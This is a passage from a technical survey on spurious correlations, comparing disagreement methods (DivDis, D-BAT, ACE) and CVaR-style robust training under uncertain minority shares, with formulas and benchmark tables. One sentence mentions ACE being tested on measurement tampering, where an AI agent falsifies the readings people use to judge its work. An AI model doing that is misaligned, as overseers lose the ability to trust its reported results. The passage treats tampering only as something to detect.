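where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two answers that define the group. With a batch of 64 images and a total bound of 0.1 split evenly, ACE selects three images per group. Training thus amplifies whatever differences the heads already have. The bound starts at zero and rises to its full value during training, so the heads begin with the images on which they differ most clearly.

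### The mix rate that each loss assumes

A disagreement loss should be lowest when one classifier predicts the true bird type and the other predicts the true background. Daniels and colleagues work out when this holds for each method. The value 0 means landbird or land, and 1 means waterbird or water. Let $p_1(0)$ now be the proportion of landbirds in the target data, $p_2(0)$ the proportion of land backgrounds, and $r$ the target mix rate.

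**DivDis.** Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only under independence. If bird type and background are independent, the proportion of landbirds on water is $p_1(0)\,p_2(1)$ and that of waterbirds on land is $p_1(1)\,p_2(0)$. The mix rate is their sum,

$$r^*=p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0).$$

The converse also holds, because the mix rate of any two binary features equals $r^*$ minus twice their covariance, and binary features with zero covariance are independent. The true pair therefore minimises DivDis's loss only if $r=r^*$. If either feature is evenly split, $r^*$ is 0.5, whatever the proportions of the other.

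**D-BAT.** The loss is the negative log of the probability that the two classifiers disagree. For the true pair, that probability is 1 on a conflicting image, giving a loss of zero, and 0 on an aligned image, giving an infinite loss. The true pair therefore minimises the loss only if $r=1$, meaning the target data contain no aligned images. Real networks are never completely certain, so the penalty is finite. If both classifiers are 99% sure of the right answers, each aligned image contributes a loss of 3.9 and each conflicting image 0.02.

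**ACE.** If the batch contains at least $k_g$ images from a group, the true pair ranks them above all others, so every selected image fits the answers ACE assigns to it and the loss is zero. If the batch contains fewer, the selection has to include an image from outside the group, and at least one of the answers assigned to that image is wrong. The true pair therefore minimises the loss whenever $\bar r_g\le r_g$ for every conflicting group, where $r_g$ is that group's true share of the target data.

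CelebA-CC shows how $r^*$ can differ from 0.5. At a mix rate of 50%, 86% of the target images show people with dark hair and 38% show men, so

$$r^*=0.86\times0.62+0.14\times0.38=0.533+0.053=0.59.$$

The true mix rate is 0.09 too low for independence. The difference looks small until one works out the group shares:

| Group | True share of target data | Share under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 49% | 53.3% |
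| Dark-haired men | 37% | 32.7% |
| Blond women | 13% | 8.7% |
| Blond men | 1% | 5.3% |

To make the heads independent without changing their overall proportions, DivDis has to find more than five times as many blond men as the data contain. Most of the images it counts as blond men must therefore be misclassified.

The value of $r^*$ also changes with the mix rate itself. Daniels and colleagues changed the mix rate by adding or removing conflicting images, which changes the proportions of dark-haired people and of men. They give these values:

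| Target mix rate | $r^*$ for CelebA-CC | $r^*$ for MultiNLI-CC, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

DivDis's assumption holds at a mix rate of 0.50 on MultiNLI-CC but at 0.75 on CelebA-CC. On both datasets, the assumption is at or near its least accurate when conflicting examples are rare.

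ACE's condition applies to each group separately, so a bound that is right for the total can still fail when the groups are unequal. On Waterbirds-CC at a mix rate of 50%, an evenly split bound of 0.5 assumes 25% for each group, but waterbirds on land make up only 10%. The highest evenly split bound that holds is 0.2 on Waterbirds-CC and 0.02 on CelebA-CC. The variant without the even split selects the highest scores from both groups together, so only the total has to be right. On CelebA-CC, however, dark-haired women alone could fill the selection.

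Training may not find the true pair even if that pair minimises the loss, because other pairs may do equally well. Daniels and colleagues point out that the true pair minimises the loss even in ordinary training under complete correlation, since it fits the labels perfectly. If the true mix rate is 50% and ACE's bound is 0.1, a pair of heads that disagrees on only a fifth of the conflicting images can also reach zero loss. Lowering the bound makes ACE's assumption more likely to hold but rules out fewer wrong pairs.

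These conditions also settle a dispute between the first two papers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* rejects complete disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite can rely on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information the wrong measure of disagreement because it is as high as possible for two classifiers that always give opposite answers. In their example, minimising mutual information selects the wrong classifier and maximising disagreement selects the right one, but all the unlabelled points are conflicting, which is the one case that suits D-BAT.

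### A two-dimensional example

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* works through a similar example at other mix rates. The data are points in a square, and the classifiers are straight lines through its centre. The true class depends on whether a point is left or right of the centre, and the spurious attribute depends on whether it is above or below. All the labelled points are in the top left and bottom right quarters, where the two cues agree. The first classifier has learned the spurious attribute, so its boundary is horizontal. The correct boundary for the second classifier is vertical, at 90°.

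The paper gives the solution for D-BAT and for DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains the classifiers one after the other. In terms of the mix rate $r$, the angle of DivDis-Seq's second boundary is

$$90^\circ-\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r}$$

for mix rates from 50% to 100%. This is the line that disagrees with the first classifier on exactly half of the target points. The error rates below follow from the geometry:

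| Target mix rate | DivDis-Seq's boundary | Its errors on target data | D-BAT's boundary | Its errors on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90° (correct) | 0% | 180° | 50% |
| 75% | 56° | 25% | 180° | 25% |
| 100% | 45° | 50% | 90° (correct) | 0% |

At 180°, the boundary is horizontal again but the classes are swapped, so D-BAT's second classifier predicts the opposite of the first and gets every labelled point wrong. The boundary jumps from 90° to 180° because the analysis assumes complete certainty, which makes the loss on any aligned point infinite. In experiments with finite samples, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually as the mix rate fell.

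The proposition does not cover mix rates below 50%, where most minorities in this subject lie, but counting shows the problem there. Suppose the classes and backgrounds are evenly split and only 10% of the target images are conflicting. Two classifiers that each keep the even split must disagree on 50% of the images to be independent. At least 40% of all target images must then be aligned ones on which one of the classifiers is wrong. Complete disagreement would raise that share to 90%. Training on the labelled data discourages such errors, since those images are also aligned, but the disagreement loss encourages them.

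### Results on images

The same paper tested both methods on MNIST–CIFAR and on FashionMNIST–MNIST, which joins digits to pictures of clothing. As in the square, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%. At other mix rates, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. Both methods approached chance as the mix rate approached zero, as any method would.

On MNIST–CIFAR, the methods still did best at different mix rates even after the experimenters tuned the weight of the disagreement loss separately for each mix rate, using labelled validation data without a spurious correlation. Training more than two classifiers didn't help either.

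The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC. The figures are average test accuracies in per cent:

| Target mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Between mix rates of 50% and 100%, average accuracy changes by 1.8 points for D-BAT and 1.3 for DivDis-Seq. The order is as predicted, but a practitioner could reasonably ignore differences this small. But average accuracy can hide a failure on blond men, so the effect on the worst group may be larger.

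D-BAT can also be useful when its assumption is false. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that it finds the second feature when all the target data are conflicting, but in their main experiments the spurious feature was random, which gives a mix rate of 50% for two classes. D-BAT reached 94.8% on the digit-and-clothing images and 73.3% on the digit-and-vehicle images, while ordinary training reached 52.9% and 50.0%. The researchers chose weights for the disagreement term between one millionth and 1. They recommend a small weight when the target data resemble the training data, because strong disagreement could then force the second classifier into errors. Tuning the weight partly replaces knowing the mix rate, but they tuned it by accuracy on labelled validation data.

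The mix rate also depends on which cue the first classifier has learned. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* shows this using photographs and two spurious cues. A simple fully connected network tends to learn one cue, and a convolutional network (ResNet18) tends to learn the other. Both cues match the class perfectly in the labelled data. In one set of unlabelled images, the fully connected network's cue always conflicts with the class, and ResNet18's cue conflicts half the time. In the other set, these rates are reversed.

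| Cue that always conflicts in the unlabelled data | D-BAT with simple network | D-BAT with ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network's cue | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's cue | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network succeeds when the mix rate for its own cue is 100% and does little better than chance when that rate is 50%. An estimate of the mix rate is therefore of little use here unless it is for the cue the network learns.

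Even the right amount of disagreement does not guarantee a useful classifier. The paper proves that for $n$ target examples there can be $2n-1$ classifiers that all fit the labelled data, agree with each other on at most half of the target examples, and do no better than chance. Disagreement methods succeed only because networks tend to learn some patterns over others, and results depend heavily on which network is used. On Waterbirds-CC and on a dataset of household objects, the best combination of architecture and pretraining beat the second best by 10 to 20 points.

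The paper suggests either mixing the two losses in proportions based on an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting target data with a suitable rate. *Diversify and Disambiguate* did something close to the second in an experiment on chest X-rays, where a drain used to treat a collapsed lung is a misleading sign of the condition. The target data contained equal numbers of images with and without a drain. Selecting them required knowing which images showed a drain, but disagreement methods are supposed to work without that information.

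### Five mix rates on six datasets

Daniels and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing DivDis, D-BAT, ordinary training and two versions of ACE (with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5) at target mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Three of the six datasets (points on a grid, MNIST–CIFAR and FashionMNIST–MNIST) were artificial, with conflicting groups of equal size. The others were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-class MultiNLI-CC. They measured average accuracy on both cues, compared with ordinary training, and used test labels to decide which head represented which cue.

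The results largely matched the theory. DivDis reached its highest accuracy at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat all the other methods at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. Its assumption still held at the higher rates, so accuracy probably fell because such a low bound leaves too many wrong pairs with zero loss. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat the other methods at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates.

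Setting the bound too high looks less harmful in the separate results for each dataset. On the three realistic datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had worst-group accuracy about as high as the other methods, or higher, at nearly every mix rate. Raising the bound gradually during training probably contributes to this. At a true mix rate of 25%, a bound that rises steadily from zero to 0.5 is valid for the first half of its rise. When the bound was not raised gradually, ACE with a bound of 0.5 did substantially worse at low mix rates.

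D-BAT's low scores are harder to interpret. Daniels and colleagues chose every method's settings without target labels, using the total loss on held-out labelled and target data. This suits ACE, but for D-BAT it rewards disagreement on every image, even when most images are aligned. They ended up with a disagreement weight of 0.15 on Waterbirds-CC, while Pagliardini and colleagues chose 0.0001 for the original Waterbirds. Because D-BAT's two networks trained in turn, each also got only half the usual number of passes. The comparison is fair for a practitioner who has no target labels, but it probably understates how well D-BAT can do when some are available.

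### When the labelled data contain some conflicting examples

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds, where 5% of the labelled images are conflicting. In one version, both heads learned from the bird labels. In the other, the second head learned from background labels instead. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation for the worst group:

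| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group | Bird, with background labels | Background, with background labels | Worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | – | – | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
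| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 is clearly better than DivDis at recognising the background without background labels (90.7% compared with 72.9%). Its lead of 3.2 points on the worst group is well within DivDis's variation between runs. With a bound of 0.1, ACE was barely better than ordinary training on the worst group. This lower bound is valid if the target images have the same 50% mix rate as the test images, so this is another case where a safe assumption gave a weak result.

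The scores for the older methods are well below those in their original papers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports 81.0% on the worst group for DivDis, with settings chosen by average accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues report 88.7% average accuracy for D-BAT, compared with 60.2% here, although the two papers' figures for ordinary training differ by only about one point. Both original papers used target labels to choose settings. The 28-point gap for D-BAT suggests that how settings are chosen can matter more than the differences between the methods.

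None of the methods is competitive when group labels are available. With background labels on every training image, ACE reached at most 75.6% accuracy on the worst group, while group DRO reached 91.4% in the original Waterbirds experiments.

ACE was tested on measurement tampering, where an AI agent falsifies the readings people use to judge its work. About 10% of the target data were fake positives. With a bound of 0.1, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on one dataset and beat simple baselines on another.

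### Estimating the mix rate from the validation loss

A method's losses do not always show when its assumption about the mix rate is wrong. In the square at a mix rate of 100%, DivDis-Seq's diagonal boundary fits all the labelled points and is exactly independent of the first classifier, so both losses are at their minimum even though half of the target predictions are wrong. D-BAT's error is detectable because its second classifier starts to get labelled points wrong. Daniels and colleagues found the same difference on real datasets, where loss on held-out labelled data predicted D-BAT's test performance well but was roughly uncorrelated with DivDis's.

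For ACE, loss on the labelled data was misleading, since runs with a lower loss tended to have a higher test error. But the total validation loss, which adds ACE's disagreement loss on held-out target data, predicted test accuracy almost perfectly. Daniels and colleagues therefore propose using the total loss to estimate the mix rate:

1. Choose a range of values for the total mix rate and for the share of the smaller conflicting group.
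2. Train ACE with each combination as its lower bounds, and record the total validation loss.
3. Smooth the results to show how the loss varies with the bounds.
4. Select the highest bound at which the loss is still low.

ACE's loss is an average over the selected images, so selecting more of them does not by itself raise it. While the bound is below the true rate, ACE can select only conflicting images, and the loss should stay about level. Once the bound passes the true rate, some of the selected images must be aligned, and the loss should rise. At a true rate of 10%, at least a fifth of the selected images are aligned if the bound is 12.5%, and at least half if it is 20%. If the heads are 99% sure of the right answers, each aligned image adds about 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.02 for a conflicting one.

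The level stretch is an idealisation, because the loss can rise slowly before the bound reaches the true rate. ACE selects the highest-scoring images first, so raising the bound adds images about which the heads are less certain. This matters little for artificial images, where almost every conflicting example is obvious. The rise should be more gradual in photographs, where some birds are small or partly hidden.

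The results fit this account. Daniels and colleagues tested the procedure on four image datasets and describe the signal as very strong on MNIST–CIFAR and FashionMNIST–MNIST and moderately strong on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. They report density plots but no estimated rates or errors, so one cannot compare the procedure's accuracy with that of best bin estimation or an adjusted count. The default versions of their datasets mostly have mix rates close to 50%, so the test probably provides little evidence about minorities of 5% or less.

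The user must also decide how much the validation loss may rise. Daniels and colleagues selected the highest bound whose validation loss was within the 20th percentile, and they acknowledge that they chose this threshold using the true mix rates and the test performance. A user without that information would have to hope that the same threshold suits a new dataset. Elsewhere, Daniels and colleagues describe the threshold as 20% of the *range* of the validation loss, which is a different rule and could select a different bound. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because every point on the grid requires a full training run.

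Even a well-chosen threshold would not protect against the false minority described earlier, such as aligned birds in snow when the labelled data contain no such images. The heads can learn to give opposite answers on the snow images and still make no errors on the labelled data. The loss would then stay low until the bound reached the combined share of conflicting and snow images. Daniels and colleagues recognise that heads may disagree over unrelated features, and Pagliardini and colleagues report the same weakness in D-BAT when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a second cue.

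The estimate can also be too low. If the heads never learn to recognise a very rare group, such as the blond men in CelebA-CC, any bound that requires them to select even a few such images will raise the loss, so the procedure will estimate the smaller group's share as near zero.

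## What can be done with only a lower bound on the share?

A training method can protect a minority group without identifying its members if it is given a lower bound α on the group's share of the dataset. The method keeps the average loss low on every subset that contains at least a fraction α of the data. The minority group is one of those subsets, so its average loss stays low too.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* for systems such as speech recognisers, whose operators may not know which users have a minority accent. They were also concerned that users who get poor results leave, which makes the minority even smaller the next time the system is trained. A lower bound that holds today may therefore be false later. They tested their method on text autocompletion, with ratings from crowd workers and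 simulated changes in the user population. Median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the fraction willing to keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85.

The usual form of the guarantee is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) introduced earlier. If ℓ is the loss on a random example, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

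where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The best η is the loss that a fraction α of the examples exceed. The second term is then the average amount by which they exceed it, so the sum is the average loss over the worst α of the examples. No subset of that size or larger can have a higher average loss.

The bound has to hold for each group's share of the whole dataset, which means an α of at most 1.2% for Waterbirds. A lower limit on the mix rate, such as the one that remains when irreducibility fails, is not enough. It protects the conflicting examples taken together, but the smaller conflicting group could still do badly. (ACE's lower bounds have a different purpose, which is to decide how many target images its two heads should disagree on.)

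### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier has an error rate of 40% on a 5% minority and 5% on everyone else. Its overall error rate is 2% + 4.75% = 6.75%. With 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the worst α of the examples consists entirely of mistakes until the mistakes run out. The guaranteed worst-case error is therefore

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{6.75\%}{\alpha}\right),$$

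which is 100% at an α of 5%, 67.5% at 10% and 34% at 20%. The guarantee at 5% is valid but says nothing, since no error rate can exceed 100%. The one at 20% is more informative but doesn't apply to a 5% minority, whose actual error rate of 40% is higher.

The formula depends only on the overall error rate, so a classifier with 6.75% error in every group would get the same guarantees. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that, among classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, the one with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR, so minimizing CVaR gains nothing over ordinary training. If α is so small that every available classifier has a CVaR of 1, CVaR cannot rank them, as *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out.

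Practical methods avoid this by training on a smooth loss, which also depends on how confident the classifier is. Zhai and colleagues instead pick one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. If five classifiers each have 90% accuracy and at most one of them is wrong on any example, picking at random lowers the worst-case error at an α of 10% from 100% to 20%.

Hashimoto and colleagues used a different set of worst cases, based on the chi-square divergence, partly because it worked better than the alternatives in their tests. This set contains every α-sized subset as well as other reweightings, so its guarantee is never tighter than CVaR's. In the example above, the guarantee is still 100% when α is 20%.

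### Mislabelled examples

A mislabelled image has a high loss under any classifier that recognises the bird correctly. If 2% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 96 images would be mislabelled, more than enough to make up the 1.2% of images with the highest loss. Training would then concentrate on fitting the wrong labels, and waterbirds on land might get no extra weight.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *DORO* using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, both CVaR and chi-square training did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. Both methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods much worse again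 but had little effect on ordinary training.

The flipped labels are the stronger evidence, because the removed examples were not necessarily errors. The experimenters removed high-loss examples as probable outliers, but JTT treats such examples as probable members of a minority, and it is impossible to tell from the losses alone which view is right.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy has the same difficulty. In each batch, their method discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest loss and applies the robust loss to the rest. To remove all the noise, ε has to be at least the true noise level. But an ε of 2% on Waterbirds could discard all 56 waterbirds on land. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also criticises the algorithm for having no convergence guarantee and a filter that can fail on problems as simple as estimating a mean. Recent work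 still needs both the size of the subpopulation and the fraction of outliers. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), for example, has a parameter for each.

### Comparison with group-aware methods

On the standard benchmarks, CVaR training has recovered only a small part of what group labels can provide. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent from Liu and colleagues, who chose every method's settings using group labels on the validation data:

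| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, CVaR DRO closes a little over a quarter of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports the same ranking on CivilComments, but with much lower figures: about 2% for ordinary training, 23.0% for CVaR and 51.6% for an extension of group DRO.

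A wrong α explains only part of this. Even on CelebA, where α matched the share of blond men, Liu and colleagues found that the worst 0.85% of examples included only 13% of the blond men, and 87% of those examples came from other groups. On Waterbirds, with an α of 20%, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the worst examples, which at some points in training included only a fifth of that group.

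The set of worst examples also changes as the classifier learns. "Just Train Twice" tests whether this matters by recomputing JTT's error set during training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with recomputation every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1% with recomputation every 10. Much of JTT's advantage seems to come from keeping the extra weight on a fixed set of examples.

### Limiting the subpopulations

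The guarantee is so pessimistic because it covers every possible subset, including the set of all the classifier's mistakes. No real group is defined that way. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, therefore consider only subpopulations defined by covariates, meaning recorded features of the examples. If $Z$ stands for the chosen covariates, they replace each example's loss with the average loss of examples that share its covariates,

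$$\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid Z],$$

and take the CVaR of that. Averaging removes the part of the loss that comes from chance.

In the worked example, let $Z$ be the combination of bird type and background, so that μ is 40% for the minority and 5% for everyone else:

| α | Guarantee over all subsets | Guarantee over subsets defined by $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 40% |
| 5% | 100% | 40% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 22.5% |
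| 20% | 33.8% | 13.8% |

With these covariates, setting α too low does no harm, because the guarantee never exceeds the minority's true error rate. The guarantee is still wrong for the minority if α is too high.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with a regression problem. A minority of 15% lies to the left of zero and has no noise, while the majority lies to the right and is very noisy. An ordinary fit has an average loss of 1.00 on the minority and 0.80 on the majority. At an α of 15%, the worst of all the allowed subsets has an average loss of about 1.89, and three quarters of its examples are noisy ones from the majority. Restricting the subsets to those defined by position lowers the worst-case loss to about 1.16, much closer to the minority's actual loss.

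The usefulness of the restriction depends on the choice of covariates. If $Z$ were the time of day and unrelated to the background, the error rate would be 6.75% at every value of $Z$, which would hide the minority's higher error rate. If $Z$ included everything about the image and its label, the guarantee would be as pessimistic as before.

### Evaluating a finished model

Training against these restricted worst cases is expensive. Each step of the original procedure solves a problem with $n^2$ variables for $n$ examples. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the idea only to evaluate models that already exist:

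1. Split the evaluation data, and use one part to train a second model that predicts the classifier's loss from $Z$.
2. In the other part, select the fraction α of examples with the highest predicted loss.
3. Average their predicted losses, and add a correction for the difference between their actual and predicted losses.
4. Repeat with the parts exchanged, and average the results.

The result is essentially the average actual loss of the selected examples. If the second model is poor at predicting which examples have high loss, it selects the wrong ones and the estimate is too low.

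Li and colleagues suggest choosing α from a known group of similar size. In data on the blood thinner warfarin, they use 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the patients. Alternatively, one can set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the worst case stays below it. They call this threshold α\* a certificate of robustness. In the worked example, with a maximum error of 20%, α\* is 11.7% when $Z$ identifies the groups and 33.8% over all subsets. A lower bound on the minority's share guarantees that its loss is acceptable if the bound exceeds α\*. Here the share is only 5%, so there is no such guarantee, and the group's error of 40% is indeed above the maximum.

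On the warfarin data, with 4,788 patients, a linear model predicted the dose about as well as three more complicated models, even at an α of 5%. But for all four models, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average loss.

They also compared four models for classifying land use in satellite images, all with an accuracy of about 60% on images from before 2013. A network trained for invariance had the best average loss, but a model based on CLIP did best in the worst-case evaluation, especially at small α. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model reached 56% accuracy overall and 38% on images from Africa, while the others reached 51% to 53% overall and 31% to 33% on images from Africa. The worst-case evaluation had therefore identified the best model without using the later images, though this is only one choice among four models.

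### Searching over possible group assignments

When some examples have group labels, *worst-off DRO* can use them to narrow down the worst case. The method, introduced in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022), considers all group assignments consistent with the known labels and the groups' estimated shares, and trains against the worst of them. It avoids predicting the missing labels because guessing people's race or sex could violate their privacy.

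Let $\hat g_{ij}$ be the fraction of example $i$ assigned to group $j$, with the fractions for each example adding up to 1. For $N$ examples and estimated shares $\bar p_j$, the allowed assignments satisfy two conditions:

$$\hat g_i=g_i\ \text{ for every labelled example},\qquad \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat g_{ij}-\bar p_j\right|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every group } j.$$

Here ε is a tolerance for errors in the shares. If the true assignment satisfies both conditions, the worst-off loss is at least as high as the loss that group DRO would minimise with complete labels. Keeping the worst-off loss low therefore keeps the true worst group's loss low.

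With no group labels and a tolerance of zero, the worst assignment puts the highest-loss examples in the smallest group, and the method reduces to CVaR with α equal to that group's share. Group labels make the worst case less extreme by fixing some of the group's members. In the worked example, the worst-case error for the 5% minority is 100% with no labels, 94% if a random tenth of the examples have labels, and 70% if half do. The conditions do not use the class labels, so the method can assign a landbird to a waterbird group. Ruling that out could tighten the bound.

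A larger tolerance makes it more likely that the true assignment is allowed, but it also allows more wrong ones. Lokhande and colleagues prove a bound on that probability. On Waterbirds, with 508 labelled images, the bound requires a tolerance of more than 6 percentage points for 95% confidence about a single group, which is five times the smallest group's share. The bound is conservative, though, as a direct calculation for a share of 1.2% gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. In Lokhande and colleagues' tests, tolerances from 0 to 1 point did about equally well, and much larger ones lowered accuracy.

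Estimating the shares from the labelled examples requires the group labels to be *missing completely at random*, meaning that every example is equally likely to lack one. This is doubtful when people choose whether to disclose their group. If a minority makes up 5% of the data, and only 5% of its members disclose their group compared with 10% of the majority, its estimated share is 2.6%. A tolerance of 1 percentage point then excludes the true assignment, and the guarantee no longer applies. If the chance of a missing label depends only on recorded features, one can correct the estimate by weighting the labelled examples.

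The table shows percentage accuracy on the minority group when about 10% of the training data has group labels. This version of Colored MNIST has three groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60 | 13 | 68 | 45 |
| Chi-square training, no group labels | 65 | 10 | 68 | 39 |
| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44 | 36 | 67 | 40 |
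| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 39 | 71 | 49 |
| Group DRO, all group labels | 83 | 50 | 82 | 80 |

Worst-off DRO is best or tied for best among the methods without full labels, but on Waterbirds it only equals a method that uses no labels. On CelebA it closes about a tenth of the gap to full group DRO, using 8,030 labels. SSA and BARACK, which predict the missing labels, exceeded 80% on CelebA with fewer than 1,000. Some of the difference may arise because Lokhande and colleagues first selected models by average accuracy. Still, protecting against every consistent group assignment appears to give much lower accuracy than relying on a reasonably good guess.

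### Choosing α

Recent papers explain why α is hard to choose but do not show how to find it from unlabelled data. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) takes a lower bound on the smallest group's share as given. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that picking the α with the tightest guarantee on new data fails, because that α is always 1, which is ordinary average loss and did not give the best balance of precision and recall.

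An α above the true share sometimes still works. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a classifier trained for minorities of at least 20% still had 75% accuracy on a minority of 1%. When Duchi and colleagues trained for 15% and tested on the worst 5%, only one of their three approximations did reasonably well.

Choosing a very small α to be safe also makes CVaR harder to estimate. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that estimating CVaR to a given accuracy can take about 1/α times as many examples as estimating an average. At an α of 1.2%, that is more than 80 times as many.

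## How does a wrong share distort a robustness evaluation?

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of aligned images right and 60% of conflicting ones, whichever bird they show. Two careful evaluators can still report quite different accuracies for it if they disagree about how common conflicting images are or which images are conflicting. Small groups and model selection distort the reported accuracies further.

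### The wrong weights in an average

The classifier's average accuracy at a mix rate of *r* is

$$0.95\,(1-r)+0.60\,r = 0.95-0.35\,r,$$

which is 93.25% at a mix rate of 5% and 77.5% at 50%. Its worst-group accuracy is 60% at both, as long as the evaluator has the true group labels.

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) follow Sagawa and colleagues in weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. They do this so that the average estimates accuracy on new data like the training data.

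An error in the share shifts this average by the size of the error times the gap in accuracy, so here each percentage point of error shifts it by 0.35 points. For example, counting Kumar's flags put the conflicting share of landbirds at 10.5% instead of 5%, which would lower the average from 93.25% to 91.3%.

Such a small error matters mostly when it changes which of two classifiers has the higher average accuracy. For example, a second classifier might get 85% of conflicting images and 90% of aligned images right. The first classifier would then have the higher average at mix rates below 16.7%, and the second at rates above that. Someone who expects a mix rate of 10% and chooses by average accuracy would pick the first. If the true rate were 25%, the first would average 86.25% and the second 88.75%.

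The gap between worst-group and average accuracy, which Joshi and colleagues use to measure disparity, also depends on the share. The first classifier has a gap of 33.25 points at a mix rate of 5% and 17.5 points at 50%.

The distortion is much larger if someone uses the average to work out the minority's accuracy. Suppose an evaluator knows that the classifier is right on 93.25% of all images and on 95% of aligned ones. If *s* is the assumed conflicting share, the implied accuracy on conflicting images is

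$$0.95-\frac{0.0175}{s}.$$

This calculation gives the correct 60% with the true share of 5%, but it gives 51% if the share is assumed to be 4% and 77.5% if it is assumed to be 10%. The results vary this much because the calculation divides by the share, and dividing by a small share magnifies any error in it.

### The wrong images in the minority group

Without group labels, an evaluator may measure accuracy on an inferred minority group instead. In the group that Kumar's blur test flagged on Waterbirds, only 36.6% of the images were conflicting. If the flags are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes within each true group, its measured accuracy on the flagged images is

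$$0.366\times 60\%+0.634\times 95\% = 82.2\%.$$

On the unflagged images it is 94.4%. The apparent gap between the groups is therefore 12 points, compared with a true gap of 35.

The amount of contamination depends on the mix rate of the evaluation data. Kumar's test flagged 70.4% of all conflicting images and 6.4% of all aligned ones. If those rates stayed the same on other data, the same test would give these results for the same classifier:

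| Mix rate | Flagged images that are conflicting | Measured accuracy on flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 91.5% |
| 5% | 36.6% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 54.9% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 91.6% | 62.9% |

An evaluator who checked the test on evenly split images would conclude that it works well, then badly overestimate accuracy on the minority group when the data is skewed.

Someone who knows the fractions can undo the mixing. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the measured accuracies on flagged and unflagged images, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the fractions of those images that are conflicting. The accuracy on conflicting images is then

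$$\frac{(1-p_0)\,m_1-(1-p_1)\,m_0}{p_1-p_0},$$

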